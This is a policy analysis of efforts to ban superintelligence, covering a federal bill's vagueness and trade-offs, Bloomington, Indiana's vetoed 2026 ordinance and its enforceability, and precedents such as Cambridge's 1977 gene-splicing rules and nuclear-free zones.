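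Most of this dispute is about facts, such as how far behind China is, whether it would agree to inspections, and whether anyone can control a superintelligent system. Part of it is about values, because someone might accept a greater risk to everyone to avoid living under a rival's power, and facts about China's capabilities could not prove that preference wrong.

### Can people know that they are breaking the law?

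American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. This makes "exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains" a risky basis for a 20-year sentence. Superintelligence has no agreed technical threshold, so an engineer might help build an illegal system before anyone could tell it was illegal.

A White House executive order of 29 September has made the term "superintelligence" more confusing by directing agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The order does not change statutes, so it would not alter the bill's meaning. But the government will find it harder to explain why superintelligence is a crime when it uses the same term for customer service chatbots.

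Supporters can point out that Congress often writes a broad prohibition and lets an agency fill in the details. The new department could publish a list of tests and the scores that count. Courts are also more forgiving of a vague law if prosecutors must prove that the accused knew what they were doing. Several companies have announced that they are trying to build superintelligence, so their intent would be easy to prove if the sponsors kept the ban on attempts.

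The pause has much less of this problem because it depends only on a count of operations. I think the objection is strong against the ban as worded, though better drafting could meet much of it. Better drafting would not settle how cautious the tests should be. A low threshold would outlaw some harmless models, and a high one might let a dangerous model through.

### Hidden training

A ban might also lead developers to work in secret. But a training run above 10²⁵ operations is hard to hide today, because it takes thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity, and hundreds of people may know about it. Companies that rent out the chips could also report large customers.

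Hiding the training run will get easier if methods improve. Developers could also get around the limits by using more computing after training, which neither the pause nor the treaty's training limits would count in full. How quickly this will happen is a factual question. Opponents take the prospect to mean that the law will soon be unenforceable, whereas Scher and colleagues take it as a reason to act early, while the necessary computing still requires buildings that satellites can photograph.

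### Lost benefits

Casar says he is excited about medical breakthroughs from AI and wants to leave room for them. The bill would still allow narrow systems below its threshold, such as those that study proteins or scan images. It would delay or prevent anything that only the most capable models could do, and nobody knows how much that is.

A rough calculation helps show what people disagree about. If the ban delayed by ten years new treatments that would have saved a million lives a year, ten million more people would die. With about eight billion people alive, the ban would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 800. Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. On his estimate, a ban that removed even a fiftieth of that danger would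 save more lives than it lost.

Anyone who accepts this way of counting should care mainly about facts, above all how likely the catastrophe is and whether the ban would prevent it. Some people reject the method, and may think a government shouldn't let identifiable patients die because of a probability that researchers cannot measure, or that companies have no right to expose everyone to such a risk however large the expected benefits. More evidence would not necessarily lead these two groups to agree.

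Some supporters of a ban want more than proof of safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that even companies that kept control of superintelligence would have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history". The Statement on Superintelligence addresses this worry by requiring public support as well as scientific consensus before anyone lifts the prohibition. The Sanders–Casar ban is permanent, although one supporter, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, recommends a ban only "for the foreseeable future". If scientists learned to build superintelligence safely, Congress would have to pass another law before anyone in the United States could build it.

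## November 2026: a city council votes to ban superintelligence

On 4 November 2026, the day after Democrats won both houses of Congress, the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7 to 0 to pass Ordinance 2026-29, which would ban superintelligence. An Indiana city ordinance needs either the mayor's approval or a two-thirds vote of the council to override a veto, so the ordinance was not yet law when supporters called it the first law in history to ban superintelligence. The mayor vetoed it on 19 November, and it has no legal force unless the council overrode her. The council could have done so on 2 December, but no report of such a vote could be found as of 4 December.

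### From a withdrawn resolution to a unanimous one

Bloomington is a college town whose largest institution, Indiana University, does a good deal of AI research. Council member Dave Rollo began his campaign there in June 2023 with eight minutes of unscripted remarks on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people in every kind of thinking. *If AI is going to kill us all* (2023), an opinion column in the B Square Bulletin, a local news site, describes the speech.

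The next month Rollo sponsored a resolution that asked officials at every level of government to learn about the existential risks of AI, according to Bloomington Common Council's *Memo from Council Office on Resolution 23-13* (2023). The resolution also called for a moratorium on AGI development until the technology was guaranteed to align with human values and well-being.

About six hours before the meeting, the council's attorney passed on an objection from the university, which feared unspecified effects on its research funding. The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn* reports that a vice provost attended the meeting but did not speak, while the head of the local economic development corporation praised the city's place on an "innovation corridor". The council dropped the resolution without a vote.

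Rollo tried again three years later with almost the same request. This time he contacted the university's school of computing beforehand, and the council passed the resolution 9 to 0 on 10 June 2026, as Bloomington Common Council's *Regular Session Memorandum* (2026) records. Mayor Kerry Thomson approved it.

News reports made the resolution sound stronger than it was. Indiana Public Media's *Council adopts resolution opposing AGI research without safeguards* (2026) describes it as opposing AGI research, and the radio station WBIW later wrote that it directed city officials to analyse the risks. The text of Bloomington Common Council's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does neither. It urges members of Congress to impose a moratorium and work on international agreements, and it invites other local governments to help raise awareness. It orders only the city clerk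 to act, by mailing copies to the state legislature, the governor, Indiana's members of Congress and the president.

The preamble also simplifies some of its evidence. It cites Anthropic as having called for a global pause, but leaves out the company's condition that its rivals stop too.

### What the ordinance would forbid

The November ordinance was meant to be binding. It defines superintelligence as a system that is capable of "vastly outperforming any human" in measures of intelligence and that improves itself autonomously, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere*. A system that outperformed everyone but relied on human engineers to redesign it would fall outside the ban.

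RedState's *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026) reproduces a post containing the main clause, written by Peter Jensen, president of a campaign group called the Safe AI Forever Institute. The clause bars any person or corporation from distributing superintelligence, permitting others to distribute it, or deploying it "into the premises of any citizen or business" in the city. It does not mention development, which the federal bill from Sanders and Casar would also prohibit. As written, the clause would let a company train a superintelligence in a Bloomington warehouse if it did not release it there, although training is also dangerous according to the control argument.

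A continuing violation could cost up to $2,500 a day, which a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns in under two seconds. According to WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the city could impose civil penalties or refer a case to the county prosecutor, but it would not have to do either. Rollo assured his colleagues in a memo that the ordinance created no financial liability because it gave the city "complete enforcement discretion". The council intended the ban as a stopgap, and it could expire if Indiana passed a suitable law.

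Accounts differ about how else the ban could end. RedState, a conservative opinion site, reports that scientists would first have to agree with 99.9999% certainty that the technology was safe, and then more than 95% of registered voters would have to approve. The vote would therefore fail if turnout was 95% or lower. Indiana Public Media reports that the council removed both the 95% requirement and possible fines for users before passing the ordinance.

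The local account is more likely to be right because it includes an interview with Rollo about the changes. *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* (Askins, 2026) also reports amendments meant to protect ordinary users and narrow the ordinance. RedState may have relied on the version that Rollo introduced in October. The requirement would probably have had little effect anyway, since a later council can normally repeal an ordinance by an ordinary vote.

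### Thomson's veto

Thomson received the ordinance on 9 November and had ten days to decide. In a statement reproduced in WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026), she accepted that increasingly autonomous AI carries serious risks and credited the council with advancing a national conversation. But she thought a law had to do more than state a principle, and she did not see how the city would identify violations, what authority it had, or what enforcement would involve. She also worried that the ordinance could discourage researchers and entrepreneurs from investing in Bloomington.

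She used her strongest language about privacy, saying that enforcement might require the city to monitor private digital activity. She found this especially troubling after the city's recent work to limit government surveillance. She was probably referring to the council's 14 October vote to ban automated licence plate readers and surveillance cameras that share footage with outsiders. Indiana Public Media's *Bloomington City Council nixes automated license plate readers* (2026) covers the vote.

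The privacy objection to the amended ordinance is weaker than it first appears. If a company sold a superintelligent system across the country, a city employee could open an account at city hall and prove that the company was distributing it in Bloomington, without anyone looking at a resident's laptop. Monitoring would matter mainly for finding a business that secretly ran such a system on its own machines.

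Thomson's doubt about identifying violations is much harder to answer. After opening the account, the employee would still have to prove that the system outperformed every human and improved itself. Proving that it outperformed every human would require an agreed set of tests, which does not exist. Evidence that it improved itself would have to come from inside a company that is probably in California, and the ordinance gives the city no way to get it.

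An override required six votes from the nine-member council. Seven members had voted for the ordinance and the other two, Sydney Zulich and Kate Rosenbarger, were absent, so supporters could have lost one vote and still succeeded. But members sometimes change their minds after a veto. In June the council voted 5 to 4 to close a downtown street to cars for part of each year. Thomson vetoed that too, and a July override attempt failed with only four votes, according to Indiana Public Media's *City council fails to override mayor’s veto of Kirkwood Avenue closure* (2026). Rollo had voted for the closure in June but spoke against it in July.

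He may not have wanted an override this time either. After the veto, he told Askins he was optimistic about working with Thomson on a version she could sign.

### What Indiana lets a city do

Rollo argues that Bloomington can set its own rules because neither the state nor Congress has legislated on the subject. Indiana's Home Rule Act partly supports him. It gives a city any power it needs to run its affairs unless the state constitution or a statute denies the city that power or gives it to another body. Courts must resolve doubts in the city's favour. The act bars cities from regulating conduct that a state agency regulates, but no Indiana agency regulates superintelligence.

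Other limits in the act matter more:

- A city can't fine anyone more than $2,500 for a first violation of most ordinances, so Bloomington could not have chosen a penalty that a large developer would notice.
- It can't imprison people for breaking an ordinance. A county prosecutor could seek a prison sentence only if the same conduct broke a state law.
- It can't hold an election without the legislature's express permission, which was another problem with the 95% vote.
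- It can't write the law for lawsuits between private parties.

The last limit weakens Rollo's argument, made to Indiana Public Media, that local bans could give individuals grounds to sue AI companies and obtain court orders against them. Bloomington cannot create a new right for one private party to sue another. At most, someone injured by a banned system might cite the ordinance as evidence in an ordinary negligence case.

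A developer could also challenge the ban as unconstitutional, arguing that it restricts speech or that a city may not burden a national market in this way. American courts usually allow local rules that treat local and outside sellers alike, unless the burden on trade is clearly excessive. Bloomington's authority to pass some ordinance on AI therefore seems reasonably secure to me. Its authority to ban superintelligence is less certain, and a judge would have to decide what counts as superintelligence before ruling on it.

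### A ban that its author calls unenforceable

Rollo concedes that the ordinance is currently unenforceable, as Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026) also reports. Experts disagree about when a system would count as superintelligent. Rollo would apply the term once AI does essentially all the work of training AI, which he expects to happen soon. At the council meeting on 18 November, he stressed that the ban did not apply to anything local businesses or the university were using.

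He also said it would not matter if Bloomington fined OpenAI $2,500 a day. He wants hundreds of cities to pass the same ban so that legislators at higher levels have to take the subject seriously. If 500 cities each collected $2,500 a day for a year from a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, they would take in about $456 million, or 0.9% of that revenue. That assumes all 500 could prove a violation and that no state or federal law overrode the bans.

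Fred Cate, an Indiana University law professor who studies cybersecurity, shares some of Rollo's worries about AI and says he admires him, but he called the ordinance pointless. He compared it to banning drugs that are "too strong" without specifying how strong that is. Cate would rather the city work on things it can control, such as rules for road cameras, a privacy ombudsman, and policies for the officials who buy its digital technology.

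The council had acted on cameras three weeks before it voted on superintelligence. Isabel Piedmont-Smith, one sponsor of the camera ordinance, wants a broader framework for evaluating new surveillance technology. A city can pursue both issues, but the camera ban covers equipment that anyone can see on a pole, and the city can comply by taking it down.

### How a law can work without penalties

Rollo rejects the charge that his ordinance was performative, but his case for it depends largely on its expressive effect, the change in beliefs or conduct that comes from a law's message apart from its penalties. Cass Sunstein, a law professor, set out the idea in *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996). Police rarely enforce rules against littering, for example, but the rules can affect behaviour by showing people what their neighbours expect. Sunstein thought a good message was not enough to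 justify a law, and that its defenders should also consider how it would affect social norms and behaviour.

In *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), Richard McAdams, another law professor, explains two ways this can happen. One is coordination. Two drivers approaching a junction both want to avoid a crash. A sign requiring one of them to give way works even when no police officer is watching, because each driver expects the other to follow it.

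A public line marking where to stop could help AI companies coordinate if every company would rather stop than race, provided that the others stopped too. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed a pause on roughly those terms. The line would not help if each company would rather keep going while its rivals stopped, because every company would then have a reason to cross it. Even companies that wanted to stop would need to know that the others had stopped, and a city council can't verify that.

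The other mechanism is information. A law can reveal what a community disapproves of, or what its legislators have learned about a danger. People who discover that most of their neighbours object to smoking indoors may stop to avoid disapproval. Indiana's legislators learned from the Bloomington vote that worry about superintelligence had reached a city council and united everyone present. They learned less about the size of the danger, because council members were mostly relying on outside experts whom any legislator could consult directly, such as the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo.

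The June resolution was better evidence of local opinion than the ordinance. All nine council members voted for the resolution and the mayor approved it, whereas only seven voted for the ordinance and the mayor vetoed it. Yet the ordinance attracted far more attention, probably because it claimed to prohibit something. Some of that attention was ridicule. Cate said he had sent articles about the vote to people he knew, and all of them had laughed out loud. A law that people find funny is unlikely to persuade them that a danger is serious.

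### Token fines in Switzerland

There is some evidence that a law can change behaviour even when its penalty is trivial. Several Swiss cantons used to require citizens to vote and fined those who didn't a few francs at most. The cantons repealed these rules at different times, so the economist Patricia Funk could compare turnout before and after repeal, and with turnout in other cantons. In *Is There an Expressive Function of Law?* (2007), she found that repeal significantly reduced turnout. The rule had probably supported a sense that voting was a duty, since it is hard to believe that so many people had been voting just to save a few francs.

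Funk's result supports the case for symbolic law, but it has limits even as evidence about Switzerland. A canton might have repealed its rule because people already cared less about voting, which would explain part of the fall in turnout. The study also measures the effect of ending a long-standing duty, and a new rule might not create the sense of duty that an old one had maintained for generations.

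The comparison with Bloomington is weaker still. The Swiss rule applied to residents, who knew what it required, could comply in an hour, and might have to explain themselves to neighbours if they did not. The Bloomington ordinance applies mainly to distant companies that compete for enormous profits and would not know when they had broken it. The ordinance could have an expressive effect on OpenAI's engineers or investors, but nothing in the Swiss evidence makes this likely.

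### Cambridge regulates gene splicing

American cities have tried to control frightening technology before. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments, which join genetic material from different organisms. Scientists disagreed about whether a modified microbe could escape and spread disease. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held crowded hearings and asked Harvard and MIT to pause the riskier experiments for three months. It later extended the pause.

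The council then gave the question to a review board of Cambridge residents, most of whom had no training in the field. After months of hearing from scientists on both sides, the board recommended letting the research proceed with extra precautions. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance based on this advice. It required laboratories to follow the federal research guidelines, which sorted experiments by danger and specified the containment for each class, and to add some of the city's own safeguards. The ordinance banned the most dangerous class.

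Cambridge could enforce this because the laboratories were in the city and belonged to universities that were not going to move. It could also borrow a technical definition that scientists had already written. A city biohazards committee oversaw the work, and the city could fine a laboratory for each day of a violation or close it. Bloomington has no comparable federal classification to borrow for superintelligence, and its ordinance creates no committee to investigate.

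Cambridge is also relevant to Thomson's fear of driving away investment, because biotechnology companies later moved there in large numbers and made it one of the industry's main centres. They came mainly to be near Harvard and MIT, but the ordinance evidently did not keep them away. Defenders of the ordinance argue that clear rules even helped, because a company knew what the city would demand before it built a laboratory. A vague ban does not give investors that certainty, so the example supports local regulation in general more than it supports Rollo's text.

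### Nuclear-free towns

The local bans that Rollo hopes will cover the country resemble the nuclear-free zones of the 1980s. Manchester in England declared itself one in 1980, and well over a hundred American towns, cities and counties had followed by the end of the decade. Most had no nuclear weapons to remove, and none could stop a missile from flying overhead. Many of the declarations were statements of opinion.

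Some American nuclear-free zones went further. Takoma Park, Maryland, barred its government from buying from companies that made nuclear weapons without a waiver. The city could enforce this rule because it governed the city's own spending. In 1983, after a campaign that stressed lost jobs, Cambridge voters rejected a stricter rule that would have banned nuclear weapons research at a laboratory in the city. When Oakland, California, restricted nuclear weapons work, the federal government sued and a judge struck the law down.

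| | Cambridge, 1977 | Takoma Park, 1983 | Bloomington, 2026 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Laboratories in the city | The city government | Anyone distributing or deploying superintelligence in the city |
| Trigger | Experiments listed in federal guidelines | A contract with a maker of nuclear weapons | A system that vastly outperforms any human and improves itself |
| Duty | Follow the guidelines and extra city rules | Buy from someone else, or obtain a waiver | Keep the system out of the city |
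| Proof of compliance | Oversight by a city committee | The city's purchasing records | None specified |
| Sanction | Daily fines, or closure | The company loses the contract | Up to $2,500 a day, if the city chooses to act |

The best evidence for Rollo's strategy comes from New Zealand. By the mid-1980s, local councils representing well over half the population had declared nuclear-free zones, and in 1987 Parliament banned nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered ships from the country. The local declarations gave campaigners something to win in each town and showed national politicians how widespread the support was. But the same mass movement produced both the declarations and the national law, so no one can know how much the declarations mattered on their own. The United States had a comparable number of local zones, but Congress passed no similar ban.

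As of 4 December, no other city appeared to have copied Bloomington's ban, although Jensen had urged others to. Many local governments have restricted data centres, which are easier to regulate because they need land, water and a building permit.

If Rollo and Thomson write a new version, Takoma Park's rule may be the most useful template. Bloomington could refuse to buy AI services from a company that is trying to build superintelligence, or from one that won't allow independent evaluators to examine its models. The city already knows what it buys, so it would not need to monitor anyone. It would not need to test models either, because several companies have announced that they are pursuing superintelligence. But the city's own departments might have to give up some of the best software available.
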